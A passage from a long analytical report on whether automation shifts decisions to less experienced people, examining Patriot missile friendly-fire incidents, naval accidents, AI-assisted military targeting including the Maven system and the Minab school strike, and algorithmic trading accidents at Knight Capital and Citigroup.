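American training times could include as little as four months on the job, and more than half of the enlisted soldiers' classroom course dealt with maintenance. Israeli crew members took regular examinations and came off alert duty if they failed one. According to research cited by Hawley and colleagues, entry-level expertise takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work.

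The American figures are estimates from conversations with experts. They show that US crews qualified faster than others, but not that the Army had cut their training. Hawley and colleagues also did not compare how often the groups made mistakes. The British inquiry called the Tornado's attackers "fully trained". This is compatible with the American board's verdict, because the crew could have met the Army's standard while the board objected to the standard itself.

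Automation probably contributed to the low standard. According to Hawley, Patriot's developers assumed automation would reduce the need for training. The Army then gradually added automation over some 25 years, and the crew's job changed from operating the system to supervising a computer that operated it. Supervising required a deeper understanding of the system, because the crew had to know when the computer was likely to be wrong, but the Army went on training crews much as before.

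This is why Hawley says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice. The crew can change what happens only by noticing that the computer has misclassified something. If they don't know enough to notice, they will let every launch proceed in automatic mode and authorize every launch in semi-automatic mode. The battery will then hit the same targets as it would with nobody in the van. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the crew has formal authority but no real authority. US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the term and that officials are satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

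### Would a better crew have held fire?

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much. He argues that Patriot was so poor at identifying friendly aircraft that crews had very little time or information with which to overrule it. He puts most of the blame on the way the military buys software. The military settles the requirements first and lets users try the system only near the end, when it is too late to change the basic design. Testers had discovered that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not correct the fault and the Army did not teach crews about it.

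Accounts differ on how much time the crew that fired on the Tornado had. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. In ten seconds, an expert could have helped only by recognizing immediately that something was wrong, as Klein's fire commanders did. With a minute, the crew could have waited, and the British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar.

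To take that gamble sensibly, the crew needed to know that the computer misclassified aircraft as these missiles, and which missiles Iraq had. Years on watch would probably not have taught them either fact, because real attacks are rare and a crew that ignores a harmless track may never find out what it was. Simulated attacks, with an expert to explain each mistake, could have taught them both. The Tornado case is therefore better evidence of harm from poor training than from too few years in the job.

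The F/A-18 case is weaker evidence for either. The tactical director needed to know one setting, much as Grigorev needed to know what was in one file. A more experienced director might have remembered it, but the practice of keeping launchers on standby was less than two weeks old, so nobody had much experience with it. A clear warning on the screen might have helped as much as a better director. None of the public accounts gives the director's length of service.

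Other investigators put less weight on inexperience than Hawley does. The Defense Science Board listed the failure of the friend-or-foe system, the lack of a shared air picture, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than skies with many friendly aircraft. It noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and called for changes to training, but its published summary does not mention inexperience. Even Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much, because they did what the Army had taught them.

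Later tests did not separate the causes either. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, crews still shot at friendly aircraft too often. But Hawley points out that the Army had also trained these crews badly, and that testers who use poorly prepared crews can't tell whether a bad result comes from the people or the system. The same is true of the 2003 shootdowns. Inexperience and poor training very likely contributed, but nobody has measured how much by comparing experienced and inexperienced crews facing the same false tracks.

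By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would mean. People are bad at staying alert while nothing happens and then taking over in an emergency. The general who commissioned the laboratory's investigation had described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

### Moving the decision up

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Army Patriot units in combat, barred them from firing without its permission for each engagement, even in self-defense. This moved the decision to people higher up, but a ballistic missile will often land before a crew can request and receive permission. Hawley concludes that the change effectively took Patriot out of combat.

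That was a serious loss, because Patriot units had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the Defense Science Board. No more missiles came, so the new rule did no harm in that war, but it wasn't really tested either. As of January 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

The Army made a less drastic change to the controls. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. It requires an operator to explicitly consent to an engagement, so a commander can ready the launchers without setting one off. The setting addresses the mistake that killed the F/A-18's pilot, but it would have done much less for the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down chose to fire.

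Training changed too, though not enough for Hawley. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but the courses did not get much longer. Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school ran a trial of having crews practice under expert instructors who gave constant feedback. The trial went well, and units were then able to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part.

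Staff turnover limited what any training course could achieve. Hawley found that Patriot units lost people to two ongoing wars and to the Army's routine reassignments, so few stayed in a post long enough to master it. If the Army keeps moving crews on this quickly, beginners will keep approving launches, whichever mode they use.

### Senior officers and unfamiliar controls

On warships, experienced officers have also had trouble with automated systems. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending toward them as if to attack. The display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings during combat. Ding cites a Newsweek investigation which found that the officer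 directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes. More human control would not by itself have saved the airliner, because the crew made the error, not the automated system.

In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had not been asked to approve a machine's proposal. About an hour earlier, the commanding officer had switched the navigation system to backup mode, which let different stations on the ship take over the steering, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The National Transportation Safety Board, in the official investigation that Ding quotes, concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely. It also found that the watchstanders were "acutely fatigued",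 and investigators reported that the crew lacked training on the system.

The captain, the most senior person on board, chose the backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. His part in the accident was therefore not a case of authority passing to beginners. He had become used to the mode partly because he could not understand some of the system's automated functions during sea trials, and two other captains had advised him to use it. His experience of commanding ships had not taught him how these controls worked.

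The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. It then surveyed crews across the fleet, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. In 2019 it announced that it would bring back physical throttles.

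## Who approves military strikes when AI proposes the targets?

Patriot crews had to judge objects already flying toward them. In a modern air campaign, people choose most targets in advance and have more time to catch a mistake. AI systems now help find these targets and suggest how to attack them, but US commanders still decide what to strike. There is little public evidence that the use of AI has led to less experienced people approving strikes, and better evidence that experienced commanders have approved strikes without anyone properly checking the information behind them.

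### From a proposed target to a strike

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe the 72-hour cycle in which US forces plan air strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds what former military officials told him about the checks along the way. Together, the two accounts give roughly these steps:

| Step | Who acts | What they can change |
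|---|---|---|
| Describing the site | Intelligence analysts | What the target database records about it |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Whether a protected site, such as a school, stays on the list |
| Choosing targets | Commander, with staff | Which targets to strike, and in what order |
| Planning the attack | Headquarters planners and flying units | The weapon, aircraft and crew |
| Last check, 24–48 hours before | Reviewers | Whether a target gets a closer look |

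An optional step called target vetting also checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting.

The commander has formal authority over the strike, but analysts have a good deal of real authority because they determine much of what the commander believes about the site. If the database lists a school as a naval facility, a commander with thirty years of experience can weigh the site's military value against the risk to nearby houses and still have no reason to suspect the error.

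Targets that turn up too late for the 72-hour cycle go through a faster process. Commanders keep only a few aircraft on call for these targets, so most air strikes should, in principle, go through every step in the table.

### Doing with 20 people what once took 2,000

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines most of this work in one program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how it works. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. An analyst checks the label. A user can then select the target, compare the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and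 suggest courses of action.

Being able to use Maven does not give someone the authority to order a strike. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the program shows people different screens depending on their role and passes requests up the chain of command for approval.

The best-known claim about Maven also comes from Probasco's paper. In a series of exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The Corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

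This comparison is rough. The Corps was shooting at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Probasco does not define "performance" or report how often either cell picked a wrong target. The 20 people also had an unusually good leader, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who had coordinated artillery and other fire for a battalion and a larger task force. Colleagues called him one of the nation's best artillerymen. A less experienced team might do much worse with the same software.

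None of these accounts lists the jobs that disappeared, but many were probably closer to clerical work than to expert judgment. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staff who copy data between spreadsheets and slides, struggle to keep the versions consistent, and call individual units to ask what weapons they have. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that people used to spend about 97% of their time getting the data and 3% analyzing it. An organization could stop doing most of that data gathering without losing much seasoned judgment.

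Even so, Cukor's figures leave a gap. Three percent of 2,000 people's time is equivalent to 60 people analyzing full-time, but the new cell has only 20 people altogether. If both cells handled the same number of targets, each target would now get at most a third as much human analysis. (Cukor was speaking loosely, so this is only an illustration.)

The tedious work may also have caught mistakes, because someone who copies a target's details by hand can notice that the photograph does not match the description. Copying by hand also introduces errors, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think a shared database would prevent some that could kill civilians or friendly troops. But they warn that officers, who have learned "sometimes painfully" to double-check what they receive, may stop doing so if they believe the software has already done it. They expect some leaders to underestimate how many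 people and how much time a complex judgment still needs.

Analysts who check Maven's labels were useful a few years ago. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then.

The commander still decides whether a target is worth striking and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Army leaders have said they hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A single commander would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and 20 people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds. At that pace, a commander would have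 to delegate most decisions or approve targets in batches. The volume of targets from Maven could therefore shift authority down the chain of command even if nobody intended it, as Aghion and Tirole's account of overloaded bosses would predict.

CSIS estimates that Maven had about 80,000 users in 2026, up from 20,000 in May 2025, assuming that Palantir's claim of a doubling every six months held. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) reported that the Army was only beginning to build Maven into its training and education in March 2026. Many of these users have probably had little formal instruction in it.

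### Israel's order of October 7

Israel is the clearest recent case of military authority moving down the ranks. Immediately after the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on a wide range of targets that risked killing up to 20 civilians. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarizes the New York Times investigation that revealed the order. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select or vet targets.

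Officers could previously risk up to five civilian lives, and on rare occasions ten, according to The Jerusalem Post. The military also dropped its daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger. From November 2023 it tightened the rules again, for example by halving the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-level targets, but the rules remained much looser than before the war. The military acknowledged that the rules had changed after October 7. It said it had consistently followed the law, and that the conflict was "unprecedented and hardly comparable" to others.

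The order shifted authority downward, but to mid-ranking officers, who have usually served for years. A senior officer told the New York Times that the military leadership changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. The leadership could have issued the same order without AI.

AI may still have increased the order's effect, because an officer who can approve riskier strikes will approve more of them if a system keeps supplying targets. The New York Times reported that Israel used AI at a vast scale to find new targets and struck at a pace that made the targets hard to confirm. The supply of targets may also have made delegation more attractive, because senior officers could not have reviewed them all, but the public accounts don't show whether this influenced the order.

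Experience would have helped officers little in applying the new limit. According to Reuters, the military often estimated the number of civilians with a crude statistical model based mainly on cellphone usage, rather than by watching the building closely. If the model estimated 15 people in a building that held 40, a seasoned officer and a new one would both have seen a number below the limit of 20.

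Press reports about how officers reviewed AI-generated targets are more contested. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants. Officers reportedly approved its recommendations after considering them for about 20 seconds, and treated its output as equivalent to a human analyst's. The Israeli military answered that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and that the published figures were "baseless in fact". The Cove, a professional-education website of the Australian Army, recounts the dispute.

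If the officers' account is right, the reviewers' experience hardly mattered. Twenty seconds might be enough to notice an obvious anomaly on the screen, but not to examine the intelligence that led the system to name someone. The problem would then be that approvers had stopped examining the evidence, and replacing them would not have fixed it.

Israel may also have lost expertise among the people who inform strike decisions. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that before the war, Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had come to favor engineers over Arabic speakers and specialists in the region. Officers who approve strikes depend on such people to interpret intercepted conversations. If there are fewer of them, or if their objections carry less weight, even an excellent officer will work from worse information. The Post described changes in how the unit hired and promoted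 people but didn't measure whether they led to more wrong targets.

### The Iran war and the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The US used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reported that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic.

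A thousand targets in a day works out to one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer than that for each one, because Central Command keeps a list of targets that the US has built up over decades. But sites change, so someone has to recheck an old list before using it.

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images also showed a playground and sports markings.

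At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, The Decoder reports. Analysts reviewed the building several times without updating the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. So the military had someone with the judgment to see that the target was wrong, but the commanders who approved the strike never got the analyst's note.

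They did get a more general warning. Databases carried warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, according to sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the optional vetting, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

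If these accounts are correct, senior officers went ahead with the Minab strike despite having a reason to doubt their information, so it was not a case of novices approving what experts would have refused. In signal detection terms, the warnings gave the officers some ability to tell good targets from doubtful ones, but the rush made them reluctant to refuse.

People disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and said that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones already on a list. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. But according to Chennamkulath's summary, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg in September that it had identified a chain of failures,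 including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts are mostly compatible. If the database listed the school as a naval facility, a system relying on it could easily recommend the school as a target. People made the original error, and the software may then have moved it through the process faster and made it look as if it had been checked. Stale intelligence is well established as a cause, but AI's contribution is not. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and in October it planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US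 Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

Lost expertise may have played a part too, though AI did not cause the loss. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades when the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. This decline came before Maven was in wide use, and the shortage was another reason to want software that needed fewer people.

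Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether civilians use a building. Commanders have also strengthened procedures for rechecking planned targets. But Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, so a person has to act on what it flags.

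It is uncertain whether AI makes targeting safer overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines the US military's early use of AI in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the military introduced AI, but the rise alone doesn't show that AI was responsible, because the pace of a campaign and the rules for strikes can change at the same time.

### What US policy requires

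The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", and 42 countries called in 2025 for "meaningful human control", a phrase the US has not adopted.

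The American standard does not specify how long the judgment should take or how much experience the person needs. A commander who spends an hour on a target and one who spends 20 seconds could both claim to have exercised judgment. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian officer who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI system. The officer has never met the analysts who prepared it and has no standard procedure to follow, so he invents one. The article argues that Australia would be sending junior leaders and commanders to war to invent procedures in the same way.

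The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of military AI was also understaffed. It had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

A supplier's contract can also limit what the military does with AI. In 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models supplied Maven's language features, refused to drop terms that restricted their use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to allow "any lawful use" and labeled the company a supply chain risk. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the Pentagon's other suppliers accept the broader terms, only the law and the Pentagon's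 own policy will require a person to decide on strikes.

### Generals who decide small things

Technology can also move decisions up the chain of command. In 2009 P. W. Singer, who writes about military technology, described "tactical generals" who use live video to make decisions that captains once made. One four-star general told him about spending two hours watching drone footage of a compound, then personally ordering the strike and choosing the size of the bomb. In Garicano's terms, the network had made it so easy to consult a superior that the superior took over the decision.

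Maven could have the same effect, because it gives people at many levels a shared live view of the battlefield. A general in Florida could examine a target as easily as a major at the front. The general knows a great deal about running a war but may know less than the major about the village where the target is. And if generals routinely make decisions about strikes, majors will get less practice at making them.

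Armed forces also delegate decisions to lower ranks on purpose. US Army doctrine calls for "mission command", in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and let subordinates work out how. General Charles Krulak, then head of the Marine Corps, made a similar case in 1999 with his idea of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose choices on one street could affect a whole campaign. Krulak wanted corporals to have the training and character for that responsibility, and the Army lists competence among the principles of mission command. Both treat the junior leader's ability as a condition for delegating, but an organization with an easy-to-use tool can be tempted to skip that condition.

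A junior officer who approves a strike may have the best view of the target and may be acting under a doctrine that predates the software. The approval alone is therefore not a sign that AI has displaced experienced people.

### Does experience change how people treat AI advice?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment on how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to military AI advice. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers compared how readily people with different levels of AI knowledge and experience followed the advice.

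People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

This result is worrying for a military that is rapidly giving a new tool to tens of thousands of people, because many of them will soon know a little about it. But the participants were members of the public, and the researchers measured their familiarity with AI, not their skill at identifying aircraft. An artillery officer with twenty years of service could be a beginner by this measure and rank below a young data scientist.

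Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has come closer to studying the people who would approve strikes by surveying military officers and cadets about their trust in AI-enabled weapons. The surveys can measure whether willingness to rely on a machine varies with career stage, but finding out who relies on it at the right moments would take a test that includes some targets known to be wrong.

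## Who is in charge when algorithms trade, and does their experience matter?

Banks and brokers let computers place orders long before armed forces let computers propose targets, and public records of bad trades are better than those of airstrikes. Regulators can often reconstruct who clicked what and when. Investigators named inexperience in only one of three well-documented accidents, as one of several factors that made the harm worse. In the other two, missing automatic limits and badly designed warnings explain much more of the harm than inexperience does.

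### Who decides on an automated desk

Nobody on an automated desk approves each order that reaches the market. A trader typically gives an algorithm one large order, and the algorithm splits it into many small ones. Other people have already decided how far it may go. The London trading arm of the US bank Citigroup is a good example, because Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described its controls after an accident in 2022. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives roughly this division of labor:

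| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What to trade, how much, and with which algorithm | Trader |
| How to split the order and when to send each piece | Algorithm |
| How far a share price could move before trading in it paused | Electronic execution desk |
| Whether to release paused orders | Algorithmic service desk, part of the technology division |
| Whether trading looked disorderly | Electronic trading risk team |

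When algorithms trade, authority moves from traders to staff in other roles more than to junior staff. Technology staff can release a paused order, and whoever sets a price limit decides in advance about thousands of orders they will never see. These people may have long careers in software or risk management and still know less than the trader about why someone placed a particular order. The trader may not know which limits apply.

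Firms have also struggled to find people able to monitor trading algorithms, according to *Keeping the robots honest*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. A Citigroup risk manager told a conference that there was "no script" for managing the risks.

### Customers who do the dealer's job

Authority has moved to less specialized people more clearly in the currency market, where customers have taken over decisions from dealers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, surveyed 70 market participants for *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020).

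A company that wants to sell $100 million has traditionally asked a dealer for a price. The dealer buys the whole amount at once and bears the loss if the dollar then falls. With an execution algorithm, the company can sell in, say, 100 pieces of $1 million. It may get a better average price, but it bears the risk that the dollar falls before the last piece is sold, and it has to choose the algorithm and its settings.

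That choice takes some skill. Selling quickly pushes the price down, but selling slowly risks the market price falling before the order is finished. An algorithm that waits for good prices may never finish the order. BIS calls this a trilemma because no algorithm can minimize all three risks at once. Before these tools appeared, market-makers, hedge funds and other sophisticated institutions made such choices. By 2020, execution algorithms handled an estimated 10–20% of immediate ("spot") currency trading, or $200–400 billion a day.

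Many inexperienced customers, however, did not use the algorithms. Asset managers and hedge funds were among the most common users, and some companies avoided the algorithms because using them required too much expertise. Only five of the 15 central banks in the survey used them. All five had people oversee the trades and ran the algorithms only during their main trading hours. Some providers were also taking decisions back from customers. One considered offering a single algorithm for which customers would set only broad goals, such as the size and urgency of the trade, and the algorithm would determine everything else. Customers would find that easier to use, but the specialists who built it would have the real authority.

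The pandemic partly tested the new arrangement in March 2020, when currency markets became much more volatile and most providers reported that customers more than doubled their use of execution algorithms. BIS found no sign that the algorithms behaved unexpectedly, and those that traded more slowly generally got better prices than dealers offered. People had to manually retune some adaptive algorithms that could not adjust quickly enough. These results are mildly reassuring about customers' ability to manage without a dealer, though BIS warns that volatility was high but not extreme.

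### The fall in sterling

Shortly after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, the pound lost about 9% of its value against the dollar. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), which summarizes research by Bank of England staff, describes a fall that took about 40 seconds and mostly reversed within ten minutes.

BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), which presents an investigation by a group of central bank officials, attributes the pound's fall to a combination of causes and emphasizes the time of day. It was early morning in Asia, when few people trade sterling. Some traders had to sell pounds to hedge options, and the falling price triggered other traders' automatic instructions to sell. The futures exchange paused trading, and some dealers who relied on its prices stopped offering to buy.

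The officials also said that the staff on duty outside sterling's main time zone had less experience of trading it, lower risk limits and less appetite for risk, and knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions. The press release, BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), concludes that this lack of expertise "appears to have amplified the movement".

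The choice of algorithm can matter a great deal in such a market. Suppose a trader sets an algorithm to sell pounds at 10% of the market's total trading volume. When the market trades £10 million a minute, the algorithm sells £1 million. If a panic raises trading to £50 million a minute, the algorithm sells £5 million, just as buyers are disappearing. BIS warned about this kind of feedback in 2020. Someone who had traded sterling for years might have chosen another algorithm or stopped this one sooner. But BIS also saw signs that some execution algorithms kept buying during the sterling crash and helped the price recover.

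The low risk limits may have done as much harm as the lack of skill. A junior trader who correctly sees that the pound has become far too cheap cannot buy much of it without permission. It is sensible for any one bank to limit what inexperienced night staff can do, but if most banks do the same, few people can step in when the price collapses.

Noss and colleagues say it is difficult to know how much of the pound's fall to attribute to inexperienced staff, the futures pause or the dealers' withdrawal. They estimated how far the pound should have fallen given the orders to sell it, using data from a platform that handles 5–10% of sterling–dollar spot trading. Their model predicted a drop of 1.03% to 2.87%. The first fall, of 1.8%, was within that range, but the rest of the collapse was not. By this estimate, the selling orders explain at most about a third of a 9% fall. The other three factors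 are possible reasons for the rest.

More than a year after the crash, the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* reported that there was still no precise answer to how it started. The Irish Times' *What caused October’s sterling flash crash?* reported that the official investigation did not discuss the conduct of individual banks or traders. The Financial Times had reported that regulators were looking at the activity of a Citigroup trader in Japan. Citigroup said its trading operations had functioned appropriately in a thin market.

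Most of the banks' sterling experts were presumably asleep at the time; the banks had not used algorithms as a reason to replace them with novices. Automation may still make such gaps in experience more common, since BIS noted in 2020 that it lets customers trade in time zones outside their normal working hours.

### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million in August 2012 because of a faulty software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

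To prepare for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight had to update the software that sent its orders to market. The software ran on eight servers, which still contained an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and nobody retested the function afterwards. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Reusing the switch would have been harmless if Knight had removed the old function from every server.

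A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

On the morning of August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6.5 billion and lost about $10 million a minute.

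Experienced senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. But the monitoring screen did not show each account's limit, so they had to know it already, and the screen gave no alert when an account exceeded its limit. The account holding this position had a $2 million limit, but going over it did not stop any orders. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

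The technology team then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight stayed connected to the market throughout because it had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

The SEC does not blame the technician's inexperience, and inexperience would be a poor explanation. Anyone with a list of the eight servers could have done the "simple double-check" that the SEC says might have prevented the disaster. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have contained it. Deep knowledge of the system would have helped most during the 45 minutes of trading, when someone had to remember that the new code shared a switch with a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier. Even then, disconnecting first and investigating afterwards would have taken much less expertise.

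Senior approval had not helped either. US rules require the chief executive of a broker like Knight to certify every year that its risk controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed similar statements. The certificate said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive did not notice that this was different from certifying that the controls complied. More importantly, none of Knight's reviews had considered what would happen if the order software malfunctioned, so the chief executive approved the controls without the information that would have shown they were inadequate.

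Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of share index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares.

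The trader did check the size, but in a field that was not working. It normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. That morning the price data was missing, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, a cue that was valid on most days had stopped being valid without any obvious sign. Years of seeing the right number there could have made a trader more likely to trust it.

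A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the "soft" warnings, which do not block an order, with one click. The one warning about the order's total size gave no figure, again because of the missing data. The trader overrode all the warnings. If traders on that desk were used to overriding harmless warnings, approval fatigue may have contributed.

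A final screen then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader, who had apparently stopped reading the screens, clicked "OK". The total was more than 3,000 times the intended sale, so even a trainee who read it would have recognized the mistake and stopped.

Automatic controls stopped most of what the trader had approved:

| What happened to the order | Share orders | Value |
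|---|---|---|
| Trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| "Hard" blocks, which traders cannot override, cancelled part of it | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected part because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Other controls suspended part after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Trader cancelled what was still running | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Citigroup actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

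By value, the automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order. Some of that was luck, because the rejection of the $7 billion had nothing to do with the order's size. The algorithm also limited the damage by spreading its sales over the day. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

One more hard block, a limit on the total value of such an order, would have prevented all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the bank did not introduce one in London until 11 days afterwards. It had also loosened another control in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed the change since. As a result, trading in a share paused only after its price moved by 15% instead of 5%.

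The trader, not the people whose job was to watch, discovered the mistake. Eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader looked at a risk screen, expecting a positive position of about $1.1 billion. It showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing fast. The error was obvious because the trader knew what the position should have been. Cancelling the order took another three minutes and several attempts.

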